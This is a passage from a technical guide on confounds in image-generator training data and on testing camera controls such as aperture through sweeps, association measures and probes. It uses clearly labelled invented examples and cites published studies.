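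An archive of normally exposed photographs contains evidence about the second effect but very little about the first, because hardly anyone keeps a picture with 16 times too much light. In such an archive, the brightness of the scene, L, can be calculated from the aperture, shutter speed and ISO with the exposure equation. If a user opens the aperture from f/8 to f/2 and leaves the shutter at 1/60 second and the ISO at 100, L falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. The training pictures with those settings show dimmer places, correctly exposed. A model that receives all three settings as inputs would therefore change the light in the scene from roughly that of a heavily overcast day to that of a well-lit office, instead of brightening the picture.

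The developer therefore has to decide which effect the slider is meant to show and state it on the label. The confound table's row for aperture and exposure time depends on that decision. If the slider is meant to show the effect under automatic exposure, the change in exposure time is part of what the user asked for. If it is meant to show the effect with all else fixed, the archive lacks nearly all the pictures the model needs to learn it.

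### Which samples were kept

In another invented case, a photographer takes 1,000 pictures at a fixed shutter speed and ISO, choosing between f/2 and f/8 by coin toss. There are 250 pictures of bright scenes and 250 of dim scenes at each aperture. An editor then throws out nine tenths of the dim scenes at f/8 because they came out too dark. Of the 275 remaining pictures at f/8, 250, or 91%, show bright scenes, while the share at f/2 is still 50%. A model trained on the remaining pictures will brighten the scene when the user narrows the aperture, even though the photographer chose the apertures at random.

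The link appears because the editor judged a result that both aperture and scene affected. Castro and colleagues describe this more generally. If keeping a sample depends on two things, or on something they both cause, the kept samples show an association between the two that may not exist outside the collection. Their medical example is a set of skin photographs with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the data contain few harmless-looking moles, whatever their true diagnosis.

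Data can be selected at any stage. Filters that score attractiveness, require a minimum sharpness or remove noisy scans all act on the finished image, which the setting has already affected. Castro and colleagues warn that training programs also select data, for example by balancing classes or picking image patches that contain a lesion. They suspect that truly random selection is rare.

Randomising the setting does not help here, as the coin toss shows. The collector can avoid the problem by keeping every sample or by discarding samples at random. If neither is possible, the collector can save the settings of the rejected samples, so that a later user can compare all the samples taken with those kept. Adjusting for scene brightness would also help in the example, but it would rely on the 25 dim pictures that the editor kept at f/8, which are probably the least dim of the original 250.

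### Wrong and missing records

Even a randomised collection gives a biased estimate of a setting's effect if some files have the wrong setting recorded. Suppose the invented archive has 250 photographs in each of its four cells, so that the average blur is 7 pixels at f/2 and 1.75 at f/8. If a fault swaps the recorded aperture in a random tenth of the files, the averages become 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 6.475 pixels for files marked f/2 and 0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.275 for files marked f/8. The apparent effect shrinks by a fifth, from 5.25 pixels to 4.2, but keeps the right sign.

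Errors that depend on the device do more damage. Suppose every phone records "f/2" whatever aperture it used. The files marked f/2 then include 500 phone pictures and 250 large-camera pictures, with an average blur of (250 × 2 + 250 × 0.5 + 250 × 12) / 750 = 4.8 pixels. The files marked f/8 all come from large cameras and average 3 pixels. The recording errors have made a balanced collection confounded, with no phone pictures marked f/8, and randomising the setting cannot fix this.

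For MRI there is a test of how well software can find bad records. Avci and colleagues had trained two encoders, one for scans and one for sentences describing the settings, to give matching scans and sentences similar vectors. A low similarity then suggests that a record doesn't belong to its scan. They damaged the records of up to 75% of the held-out test scans, in three ways and at three levels of severity:

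- They altered the echo, repetition and inversion times, from small changes within the normal range up to unit errors such as seconds in place of milliseconds.
- They put in wrong tags for the series description, the sequence and the scanner.
- They deleted these same fields step by step.

They measured detection by the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With half of the records damaged, the most severe errors gave AUCs of 0.976 for wrong numbers, 0.981 for wrong tags and 0.997 for missing tags. Small numerical errors were still detectable, with AUCs of at least 0.909, but subtle wrong or missing tags were harder to find. Changes to the series description, a free-text field that sites fill in differently, barely changed the similarity because the researchers had left that field out when they grouped the scans for training.

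These results support using such a check to flag gross errors for a person to inspect. They are weaker evidence that it would catch the errors that matter most for a confound table. Avci and colleagues inserted the damage themselves. The encoders were also trained on records from the same hospitals, so the check would probably miss an error that one scanner makes in every file, which is the kind that ties a wrong value to a device.

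Castro and colleagues list three standard possibilities for why records are missing: the gaps may be unrelated to anything of interest, may depend on things that were recorded, or may depend on the missing value itself. Old manual lenses on modern cameras are an example of the last kind. They cannot send their aperture setting to the camera, and many people use them wide open for the blur. A developer who drops every file without an aperture tag removes a particular sort of wide-aperture picture, which also creates a selection effect.

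### Measuring the association

The strength column needs a number that works for categories as well as quantities. Cramér's V is a common choice. One counts the samples in each combination of setting and property (the observed count, O) and works out how many there would be if the two were unrelated (the expected count, E, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of samples). Then

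χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (n × (m − 1)) )

where n is the number of samples and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0, for no association, to 1.

In the invented two-aperture archive, the observed counts are 480, 20, 20 and 480. Each row and column holds 500 of the 1,000 photographs, so every expected count is 250 and every observed count differs from it by 230. This gives χ² = 4 × 230² / 250 = 846.4, and V = √(846.4 / 1,000) = 0.92. The coin-toss archive has a V of 0 before the editor's cull and 0.41 after it.

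V for a whole archive can be low even when one pair of settings is badly confounded. Suppose the same 1,000 photographs are part of an archive of 100,000, and the other 99,000 were taken at other apertures, with phones and large cameras equally common at each. The added cells match their expected counts exactly, so χ² is still 846.4, but V falls to √(846.4 / 100,000) = 0.09. A user who moves the control from f/2 to f/8 still switches from 96% phones to 4%. Computing V for each pair of values that users are likely to compare, and putting the highest in the table beside the overall figure, is safer.

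The counts themselves have to stand next to V, because V says little about overlap. These three archives are all invented:

| Phones at f/2 | Phones at f/8 | Large cameras at f/2 | Large cameras at f/8 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 495 | 495 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, a model would have only one photograph from which to learn what a phone does at f/8. In the bottom row it would have none, and V barely indicates the gap. Combinations of three properties also need checking, because an archive can contain phone pictures at f/8 and night scenes at f/8 but no phone pictures of night scenes at f/8.

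Cramér's V requires continuous settings to be grouped into bins, and the result depends on the bins chosen. V also comes out too high when there are many bins and few samples. In an archive of 5,000 photographs from 88 camera models at 17 apertures, V would be about 0.13 even if model and aperture were unrelated. A standard correction subtracts the expected excess.

V also can't be used to identify which route produced an association. That requires knowledge of how the data arose. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proves that an association can measure confounding when neither attribute influences the other and only outside variables link them. It compares p(a | b) with p(a | do(b)) in both directions and shows that the total discrepancy equals twice the mutual information, another measure of association. These assumptions don't hold in aperture-priority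 mode, where the aperture influences the exposure time, so the two may be strongly associated in pictures of a single scene without any confounding.

### Does a stronger association do more harm?

The best evidence that these numbers matter comes from work on image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for classification or search. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) asked why such networks respond to camera settings and file compression whose effects people can hardly see. They suspected that subjects and settings vary together in the training data, so that the settings help predict the subject.

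They first measured the association in a real collection, Re-LAION-2B, which contains roughly two billion captioned web images. About 40 million of these, or one in fifty, carry EXIF tags, so a study that needs the tags uses a strongly selected sample. Software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Images about football tended to have longer focal lengths than images of plots of land. Images of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and images of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

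Stojnić and colleagues then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each. They labelled every image with its combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO, and computed V between these labels and the topics. The first set, a uniform sample, had a V of 0.255. They strengthened the association in the second set by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each label, which raised V to 0.396. They weakened it in the third by evening out the topics within each label, which lowered V to 0.166.

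Encoders trained from scratch on these sets differed in how much the type of camera affected their ability to match photographs. The test used pairs of photographs of the same object, one from a phone and one from an older digital camera. The encoder had to find the partner of a given photograph among other pictures, which came either from the same type of camera as the given photograph or from the other type. The gap between the scores in these two conditions measures the camera's effect. It was consistently larger after training on the set with the strong association and tended to be smaller after training on the set with the weak one. The encoders trained on the weak set were also best at recognising subjects. How well the settings could be recovered from the vectors showed no such clear pattern.

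A second experiment controlled the association exactly. Stojnić and colleagues took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and recompressed every image in one of 22 JPEG formats (11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour). For each class of object they drew one of these formats at random. A chosen share of the class's images received that format and each of the rest received a random one, so that V was roughly equal to the share. The results for one network design, which two others confirmed, were these:

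- With no association, the compression was barely readable from the trained network's vectors. It became more readable as the association grew.
- Other properties, including image resizing, camera maker and aperture, also became more readable, although only the compression had been tied to the classes.
- On ordinary test images, accuracy held up under weak associations and fell under strong ones. On test images with the same link between class and compression, it rose.

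The last result shows that testing a model on data from its own archive can mislead, because a confound improves the score there. The experiment also suggests that even a small V can have an effect. In the original ImageNet, V between class and compression is only 0.047, which Stojnić and colleagues call hard to interpret, yet a network trained on those originals revealed the compression better than one trained with the association removed.

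In a variant, they tied the compression completely to some of the classes and left it random in the others. This made the networks more sensitive than giving the same share of images in every class a matching format. However, V differs between the two setups. If 20% of the images in every class match, V is 0.20, but if 20% of the classes match completely, the formula gives √0.20, or about 0.45. Complete matching in only 4% of the classes would give a V of 0.20. This is the hidden-pair problem again, since the same V can result from a weak link in every class or a complete link in a few.

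The findings above concern encoders, not generators. Encoders are trained to identify the subject, and a setting that varied with the subject helps them do that. A diffusion model can pick up a confound without this incentive, because the average it learns to predict already contains it. In a side test relevant to generators, Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had reproduced traces of processing that went with particular subjects in its own training data. The test is indirect, and it did not involve changing any of the generator's controls.

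### Reading the instrument from the pixels

A confound table built from headers can contain only what someone recorded, but the pixels may hold information about other properties too. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the image or from an encoder's vector for the image. If it beats chance on new data, the image contains information about that property that a generative model could also learn.

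Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained a linear classifier to predict acquisition metadata from the vectors of frozen image encoders. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with EXIF tags, taking at most ten a month from any one user. To keep the classifier from relying on the subject of the picture, they masked the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for an encoder to recognise objects. They also made the classes equally common and put each photographer's pictures entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising someone's style.

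Guessing among nine camera makers gives 11% accuracy. Probes identified the maker with more than 20% accuracy on every encoder trained on captioned images, and with more than 30% on some. Probes for aperture, exposure, ISO and focal length also beat chance. An accuracy of 30% is far too low to identify the maker of a single photograph, but it shows that the margins of pictures contain information about the maker.

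With medical scans, researchers can rule out the subject as an explanation more directly. Avci and colleagues used scans of ten volunteers who had travelled between scanners at several sites. A network trained on nine of the volunteers correctly identified the site for 79% of the tenth volunteer's scans. Since the same people were scanned in every scanner, the network could not have identified the site from their anatomy.

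To find a property that an archive lacks, one trains the probe on a collection that has it. Suppose nobody recorded the kind of camera in the invented two-aperture archive, and a probe trained elsewhere calls 80% of phone pictures "phone" but also calls 20% of large-camera pictures "phone". Among the pictures at f/2 it will report 0.96 × 80% + 0.04 × 20% = 77.6% phones, and at f/8 it will report 22.4%. Using the raw reports, V would be 0.55. Knowing the probe's error rates, one can correct the shares:

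true share = (reported share − 20%) / (80% − 20%)

This gives (77.6 − 20) / 60 = 96% phones at f/2 and (22.4 − 20) / 60 = 4% at f/8, which recovers the true V of 0.92. The correction assumes that the probe's error rate is the same at both apertures and in both the old and new archives. A probe that relies on sharpness would break the first assumption, since the aperture changes sharpness.

When no collection has the right labels, one can use a noise estimator trained on synthetic noise, such as that of Gu and colleagues. One can run the estimator over an archive and compare its results across values of a control that should not affect noise, such as focal length. If the noise in pictures labelled "50 mm" differs clearly from the noise in those labelled "35 mm", the cause is probably an unrecorded difference in equipment, light or editing.

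Probing for the control itself gives much weaker evidence. Aperture has a real effect on the image, so a classifier that predicts aperture from the pixels may just be measuring blur. A failed probe doesn't rule out a confound either, because a larger network may detect a property that a linear classifier missed. Labels can also be confounded with other properties. In the photograph pairs that Ramos and colleagues took to compare phones with other cameras, every phone dated from 2018 or later and every other camera from 2014 or earlier, so the "phone" label also separates newer cameras from older ones.

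### The table filled in

Here are rows for the cases above. The figures for V are from the invented archives.

| Control | Varied with | Route | Strength | Missing or rare | Expected in a sweep if learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperture | Kind of camera | Bundled equipment | V = 0.92 | Phones at f/8 (20 pictures) | From f/2 to f/8, noise and colour turn from phone-like to camera-like, and blur rises slightly instead of falling to a quarter |
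| Aperture | Scene brightness | Selection by an editor | V = 0.41 | Dim scenes at f/8 (25 pictures) | Scenes become brighter places as the aperture narrows |
| Aperture | Kind of camera | Wrong records from phones | V = 0.58 | Phones marked f/8 (none) | Phone-like pictures vanish at f/8, and blur falls from 4.8 to 3 instead of from 7 to 1.75 |
| Aperture, with shutter and ISO as inputs | Light in the picture | Compound setting | Fixed by optics | Badly exposed pictures | The scene changes to a dimmer place as the aperture opens |
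| ISO | Darkness of the scene | Common cause | Compute V from the exposure equation | High ISO in daylight | Day turns to night, and lamps and interiors appear |
| Echo time | Scanner model, repetition time | Bundled protocols | Compute V from the DICOM tags | Most combinations of tags | Texture typical of one scanner appears, with contrast that echo time alone would not cause |

Some of these predictions are much easier to check than others. An ISO control that adds street lamps has clearly failed, because changing the ISO can't add objects to a scene. Extra noise at high ISO is ambiguous, because amplification and the dim light that usually accompanies high ISO both make images noisier. When the confound and the setting change the output in the same direction, a sweep can show the total change but not how much of it the setting caused. Measuring the effect of ISO on noise therefore requires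 photographs in which someone changed the ISO but not the light.

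## Sweeping a control and recording everything that moves

In a sweep, the tester changes one control and measures how each property of the output responds. This tests the predictions in the last column of the confound table. Change is on-target if it occurs in the property the control is supposed to govern, such as background blur for an aperture slider, and off-target if it occurs in any other property. A buyer or reviewer can do a sweep without seeing the training data, because it only requires running the model.

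### The steps

1. Write at least 100 prompts of the kind users will write. Include some from the rare cells of the confound table, and some where the control should have no visible effect, such as a flat wall photographed straight on for an aperture control.
2. Fix the random seed, the guidance weight, the number of sampling steps and every other input.
3. Choose values that cover the range users can reach, spaced evenly on the scale on which the setting acts. For apertures, this means equal steps in stops, each of which doubles or halves the light (f/2, f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6, f/8).
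4. Generate the whole series for each prompt, with more than one seed if the budget allows.
5. Measure the on-target property and every off-target property named in the confound table.
6. Fit a slope to each series, average the slopes, and enter the result with its interval in the response table.
7. Repeat the sweep at several guidance weights.
8. Sweep the suspected confound and compare its pattern with that of the first control.

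A control can work well on common requests and fail on rare ones. *Bokeh Diffusion* (Fortes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a blur control that worked for most subjects, but wildlife pictures kept some background blur even when the request was for a fully sharp picture. Wildlife photographers use long lenses that nearly always blur the background, so the training data had few wildlife pictures with sharp backgrounds. When asked for more blur in a scene with no clear foreground, the model sometimes added foreground objects.

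Somebody should also look at the pictures, because measurements can miss an unexpected change. Xia and colleagues measured smiling, sex and age in celebrity faces. In one of their examples, adding a smile under strong ordinary guidance also gave the person glasses, which none of the three measurements covered.

If the setting is written in the prompt, changing "f/2" to "f/8" can alter the picture simply because the wording changed. To measure this effect, the tester runs a placebo sweep, which varies something irrelevant in the prompt, such as a file number, and records how much each property of the picture changes.

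### What a fixed seed fixes

The seed determines the random noise that sampling starts from and any noise the sampler adds later. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) switched seeds partway through sampling and found that the initial noise largely controlled the picture's content, while the later noise had no visible effect.

The picture also depends on the inputs. The network's first estimates are close to the average picture recorded at the requested setting, so if that average differs between f/2 and f/8, the two samples start to diverge at the first step and can end up as different scenes. In the invented two-aperture archive, the same seed could produce a large-sensor picture at f/8 and a phone picture at f/2.

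Fortes and colleagues saw unwanted changes in content between blur levels, even with the same prompt and seed. Yuan and colleagues showed similar changes in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two large text-to-image models, when they fixed the seed and varied only the camera setting in the prompt. A sweep should therefore measure how stable the scene is.

Keeping the noise the same also takes care. If a program draws all its noise from one random stream, the noise for each image depends on how many numbers the program has already drawn, so a restart or a different batch size can change that noise. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) avoids this by giving every prompt its own seed, 1,000,003 × s + i, where s is the run number and i is the prompt number. Every guidance weight then starts from the same noise. A simple check is to generate one setting twice and confirm that the two images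 match.

### The response table

Suppose a model has learned the invented two-aperture archive perfectly and also accepts a description of the camera in the prompt, which users normally leave out. Suppose also that phone pictures have noise of 5 grey levels, compared with 2 for large-sensor cameras, and are 10 points more saturated.

Going from f/8 to f/2 raises the share of phone-like pictures from 4% to 96%. If no seed switches the other way, 92% of the seeds switch from a large-sensor camera to a phone, and 8% keep the same kind of camera. Because aperture multiplies blur, the change in blur is best counted in doublings. The seeds that keep their camera show the correct fourfold increase, which is 2 doublings. The seeds that switch go from 3 pixels of blur to 2, a change of −0.58 doublings. The average is 0.08 × 2 − 0.92 × 0.58 = −0.38 doublings over four stops, or about −0.09 per stop.

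| Property (invented data) | Change per stop as the aperture opens | Expected from optics | Change from large-sensor camera to phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background blur, in doublings | −0.09 (−0.13 to −0.06) | +0.50 | −2.58 |
| Noise, in grey levels | +0.69 (0.65 to 0.73) | 0 | +3 |
| Saturation, in points | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.4) | 0 | +10 |

The brackets show 95% intervals for 100 prompts with one seed each. The zeros in the third column are the expected values for a slider that imitates automatic exposure with a fixed ISO, where a shorter shutter time cancels the extra light. A slider with a different label would need different expected values.

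### Sweeping the suspected confound

The last column of the table comes from a second sweep, which changes the camera in the prompt and keeps the aperture fixed. Over the four stops of the first sweep, noise rose by 2.76 grey levels and saturation by 9.2 points, each 92% of the effect of changing the camera. The matching fractions suggest that the aperture control switches the kind of camera in about 92% of pictures.

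The tester can then estimate the effect of the aperture alone. Switching cameras in 92% of pictures would change the blur by 0.92 × (−2.58) = −2.38 doublings. The blur changed by −0.38 doublings in the first sweep, so the aperture accounts for −0.38 + 2.38 = 2 doublings, the fourfold increase that optics predicts. The model had learned the correct effect of aperture, but the change of camera more than cancelled it.

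Real sweeps will be less tidy, because the subtraction assumes that the two effects add on the chosen scale and that the second sweep changes only the camera. The model also learned the second control from data, so the word "phone" may bring in kitchens and groups of friends. A match in noise alone is weak evidence, because dim scenes would raise it too, but a match across several properties is more convincing, particularly if some rise and others fall. If the model has no way to request a kind of camera, the tester can compare real photographs from the two kinds, although these will also differ in subject.

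### Computing intervals over prompts

A sweep with 20 prompts, ten seeds and eight apertures produces 1,600 images and 1,400 pairs of neighbouring settings, but the pairs aren't independent observations. Neighbouring pairs share an image, and all the series for one prompt share a subject, which affects how much changing the aperture can alter the image. Extra seeds make the result more precise for these 20 prompts, but users will write other prompts. The interval should reflect how much the result varies from prompt to prompt.

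To compute it, one fits a slope to each series, averages the slopes within each prompt, and divides the standard deviation of these prompt averages by the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose, as an invented case, that the true slopes vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that seeds of the same prompt vary by another 0.3. The standard error for 20 prompts with ten seeds is

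√(0.3² / 20 + 0.3² / 200) = 0.070

Treating the 200 slopes as independent would give a standard error of √(0.18 / 200) = 0.030, less than half the correct value. Even with unlimited seeds per prompt, the true standard error would still be 0.067. With 200 prompts and one seed each, which takes the same compute to generate, it would be 0.030. Most of the compute should therefore go to more prompts rather than more seeds per prompt.

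Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times the naive one on one reading test and 1.10 times on another. In image generation, *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To compare two ways of rewriting prompts, it averages 12 differences for each prompt (four generators with three seeds each). It then draws 200 prompts with replacement 100,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting means.

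These methods become unreliable with few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-theory intervals below a few hundred data points, and gives the same warning for grouped questions. A sweep of 20 prompts can reveal a large failure, but a narrow interval based on it would be unreliable.

### Several guidance weights

The slope in a response table is specific to the guidance weight at which it was measured. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which edits attributes in celebrity photographs, raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased a classifier's F1 score for the requested age from 42.0 to 63.4 out of 100. Avci and colleagues found that, at weights of 4 to 6, generated brain scans matched their requested metadata about as closely as real scans match theirs. A developer who chose the weight for this match would release the model at a setting where a response table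 made at a weight of 1 might no longer apply.

Comparing weights also helps locate the cause of an off-target change. At a weight of 1, the sampler follows the trained network without exaggeration, so a change already present at that weight probably comes from training. A change that appears only at higher weights comes from guidance. In the earlier invented example of devices A and B, the false effect was 40 points at a weight of 1 and 85 points at a weight of 3, so both contributed. Measuring changes relative to the results at 1, as Xia and colleagues do, isolates the effect of guidance but leaves out the effect of training. A response table should therefore give the values at each weight as well as the differences.

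Some fast models have guidance built in, so its weight can't be varied. For example, the four-step generator of Shrivastava and colleagues learned from a model that ran at a guidance scale of 8 and needs many more sampling steps.

### Three explanations for a flat sweep

If the average blur barely changes as the aperture opens, the model may be ignoring the aperture setting. Opposing effects may also be cancelling out, or the scene may be changing so much that blur rises in some pictures and falls in others for unrelated reasons.

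Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give a simple example of cancellation. They generated 1,000 data points from the formula

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

The effect of X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. Each case applies to about half of the points, so a plot of the average prediction against X₂ is almost flat, even though X₂ affects the prediction for every point. Goldstein and colleagues instead drew a separate curve for each point. They also recommend subtracting each curve's starting value, so that all the curves begin at zero and differences in direction are easy to see.

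For an image control, each prompt and seed gives one curve. In the invented archive, if 77% of seeds switched from a large camera to a phone, their curves would fall by 0.58 doublings, while the other 23% would rise by 2. The average response would be nearly flat, because 0.23 × 2 − 0.77 × 0.58 is approximately zero. Holding the camera fixed in the prompt would make all the curves rise by 2 doublings.

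Three comparisons together separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Pictures from one seed at both ends of the sweep | Separate curves | Curves with the suspected confound fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the input | They match, or differ no more than in the placebo sweep | All are flat | All are flat |
| Opposing effects cancel | They differ in the properties listed for the confound | Some rise and others fall, in distinct groups | They rise together |
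| The scene changes | They contain different objects | They jump about, and seeds of one prompt disagree | They still jump about |

These explanations can overlap, since changing the camera may also change the subject. If the curves still jump when the confound is held fixed, the tester can restrict the blur measurement to objects that appear throughout the sweep, or use an add-on that forces each picture to follow a supplied layout.

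### The aperture test

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the most directly relevant published sweep. They generated pictures at eight apertures (f/1.8, 2.8, 4, 5.6, 8, 11, 16 and 22) and counted the adjacent pairs in which the wider aperture gave the blurrier picture. They measured blur by signal energy, the sum of the squared pixel values, which falls with blurring but also with other changes, such as darkening. To score content consistency over the six apertures from f/4 to f/22, they used segmentation software to label each pixel with the kind of object it belonged to, then calculated the percentage of pixels whose label stayed the same.

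| Model | Pairs in which blur moved the right way | Content consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, with the aperture and focal length written in the prompt | 48.47% | 82.91 |
| Camera Settings as Tokens | 56.23% | 66.97 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues' lens-based model | 93.91% | 92.34 |

SDXL, a large text-to-image model, was not designed to take EXIF values. Camera Settings as Tokens (Fang et al., 2024) is closer to the controls discussed here because it was trained with aperture, focal length, ISO and exposure time as inputs. The lens-based model generates a sharp picture and then computes the blur.

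If the aperture had no systematic effect, any order of the eight energies would be equally likely, and on average half of the pairs would move the right way. The published scores come without intervals, but with 100 prompts and one seed each, the standard error of a chance result would be about 1.2 percentage points. Treating the 700 pairs as independent coin tosses would give 1.9 points, which is too large because one unusually sharp picture tends to make the comparison on one side come out right and the one on the other side come out wrong. When prompts differ systematically, counting pairs gives an interval that is too narrow instead. In a test of this size, 48.47% would be indistinguishable from chance and 56.23% would be clearly above it.

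Shrivastava and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the energy strictly increases as the aperture narrows, so identical pictures would score 0%. SDXL's score near 50% therefore means that its pictures changed from one aperture to the next, but not in a consistent direction. For Camera Settings as Tokens, a third of the pixels changed label, which suggests that scene changes explain much of its weak response.

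Fortes and colleagues tested some of the same models with a different measure. Using 20 prompts at five blur levels, they correlated each model's blur trend with that of software that renders blur onto a finished picture. A perfect control would score 1. Camera Settings as Tokens scored −0.044, close to the −0.033 of FLUX, which has no aperture input. When they combined Camera Settings as Tokens with ControlNet, an add-on that makes a picture follow a supplied layout, the correlation rose to 0.498. The model had apparently learned something about blur, but changes in the scene had hidden it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the add-on improved only some of the measures of scene consistency.

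None of these scores proves confounding. Weak training or inaccurate records could also produce a control that moves blur in the right direction only 56% of the time. To attribute the failure to a confound, one would need to tabulate what varied with aperture in the training photographs, predict the off-target changes, and compare the aperture sweep with a sweep of the confound. The lens-based model's high score shows that a model can do well on this test. But because the test records only direction, a model could score 100% while changing the blur by far too little.

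### Reversed, wrongly sized and off-target responses

A reversed response is stronger evidence of a confound than a flat one. Weak training, occasional random errors in the records and unstable scenes all pull the average slope towards zero but don't normally reverse it, whereas a confound can, as in the invented archive. The tester should first rule out a sign error, which is easy to make with apertures because a larger f-number means a smaller opening. Errors in the records that depend on the device could also reverse the slope.

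A response can be in the right direction but the wrong size. If it is too small, the records may be inaccurate or a confound may be working against the setting. Fortes and colleagues found that a version of their model trained only on ordinary photographs applied a limited range of blur, and they suspect noise in the estimated blur values used for training. That version still had a correlation of 0.705 with the reference trend, because correlation does not depend on the size of a change. If the response is too large, guidance or a confound acting in the same direction as the setting may have exaggerated it. Lowering the guidance weight to 1 helps to distinguish these two causes.

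The response table should therefore record size and direction separately. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark of physical accuracy for simulators and video models, similarly distinguishes the form of a physical law from its parameters. In generated videos of a bouncing ball, the motion could look like uniform acceleration over a short interval but have the wrong acceleration.

Off-target changes are easiest to interpret when the setting could not have caused them. *ReX-Shot* (2026) asked two image editors that follow written instructions for a new colour temperature or exposure, and one of the edited pictures had a visibly different ceiling. Neither setting can alter the ceiling itself, so the change was certainly an error. Its cause is less certain, because an editor may also redraw parts of a scene for reasons unrelated to how the photographs were collected. A confound becomes the likelier explanation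 when the off-target changes match those produced by sweeping the confound itself, as noise and saturation did in the invented table.

A control can be confounded even when the output appears to respond correctly. In the earlier hypothetical example of phones that always record "f/2", the blur changed in the right direction but by too little.

### Off-target changes that have a physical cause

Developers may reply that some off-target change is unavoidable. Mandal, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *DeltaCam* for a video model with camera controls. They trained a network to extract two vectors from a video clip, one for the scene and one for the camera effect. Their synthetic training data included pairs of clips with the same scene but different camera effects, and pairs with the same camera effect but different scenes. If the separation is complete, two clips with the same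 effect should have matching effect vectors, even if their scenes differ.

Mandal and colleagues scored this matching with a loss that is near zero for a perfect match and about 4.07 for random guessing. The loss was 0.03 for both exposure and colour temperature, but 2.84 for background blur and 2.93 for motion blur. The network could still follow changes in aperture over time, with a correlation of 0.82 between the predicted and true curves. They conclude that blur cannot be fully separated from the scene because defocus depends on depth and motion blur depends on the speed of objects. They call this a fundamental limit "rather than a model failure".

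The physical part of this argument is sound. Opening the aperture blurs a distant tree and leaves a face in focus, so the same change in setting looks different from scene to scene. The blur also removes fine texture from the background. The experiment is weaker evidence about generated sweeps because it tested vectors extracted from existing clips, and imperfect training may explain part of the high loss.

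The argument also doesn't justify a change in the scene itself. Once the focal length, focus distance and position of every object are fixed, the lens formula gives one blur width for each point at each aperture. Changing the aperture may blur the tree, but it should not move it or turn it into a different tree.

The expected column of the response table can account for the physical part of the off-target change. To estimate that part, one takes a sharp picture, renders the blur for each aperture using a depth map, and measures the same off-target properties. Fortes and colleagues did this with a measure of perceptual distance between pictures at different blur levels. The rendered reference scored 0.075, so they treated the score nearest to 0.075 as the best, rather than the lowest score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.314, and their own model built on it scored 0.080.

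Shrivastava and colleagues' results allow a similar correction to the content-consistency score. In one comparison, they kept the settings in SDXL's prompt fixed and added the blur afterwards, so the underlying scene should have stayed the same. Content consistency was still only 87.04, presumably because blur makes some objects harder for the segmentation software to label. When the settings in the prompt changed, SDXL scored 82.91, about 4 points below what a stable scene might score. Camera Settings as Tokens scored 66.97, about 20 points below, and that kind of blur can't explain so large a gap.

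## Choosing measurements that do not share the confound

A confounded control can pass a sweep if the measurement itself responds to the confound. The risk is greatest with a learned judge, a trained network that measures a property of generated samples. The segmentation software that scored scene stability in the aperture test is one example. Learned judges are useful for properties that are hard to capture in a formula, such as whether a face is smiling. But a judge trained on the generator's archive, or on one collected the same way, can learn the same confound.

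### A judge that recognises phones

Suppose a developer uses the invented two-aperture archive to train a judge to distinguish f/2 pictures from f/8 pictures. Blur depends on the scene as well as the aperture, while noise and colour identify a phone picture in almost any scene. The judge might therefore learn to label every phone picture "f/2" and every large-camera picture "f/8". It would still be right on 96% of held-out photographs from the same archive, so ordinary validation would not reveal the problem.

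The developer then scores two generators. One has learned the archive perfectly, including the confound. The other has learned the true effect of aperture and produces phone and large-camera pictures equally often at both settings.

| Generator (invented data) | Phone pictures at f/2 and f/8 | Average blur at f/2 and f/8 | Judged to match the requested aperture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96% and 4% | 2.4 and 2.9 pixels | 96% |
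| Correct | 50% and 50% | 7 and 1.75 pixels | 50% |

A developer who relied on this score would release the generator whose aperture control works backwards.

Guidance can raise such a score further. In the earlier invented case of devices A and B, the setting had no effect of its own on the picture, so a judge trained on those pictures could do no better than answer "high" for device A and "low" for device B. The score would rise from 70% at a guidance weight of 1 to 92.7% at a weight of 3. Control over the setting would seem to improve, but guidance would have strengthened only the false effect.

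### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

A tester can't compare an edited picture with the true result without a second photograph of the same scene at another setting. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues proposed checking three properties that Pearl's theory requires of any correct counterfactual (*Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, 2023). Below, f̂(x, c, c*) is the picture a model produces when it changes the settings of picture x from c to c*, and d is the distance between two pictures, measured here as the average absolute difference between their pixels.

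Composition tests whether the picture survives when the user changes nothing:

composition⁽ᵐ⁾ = d(x, f̂⁽ᵐ⁾(x, c, c))

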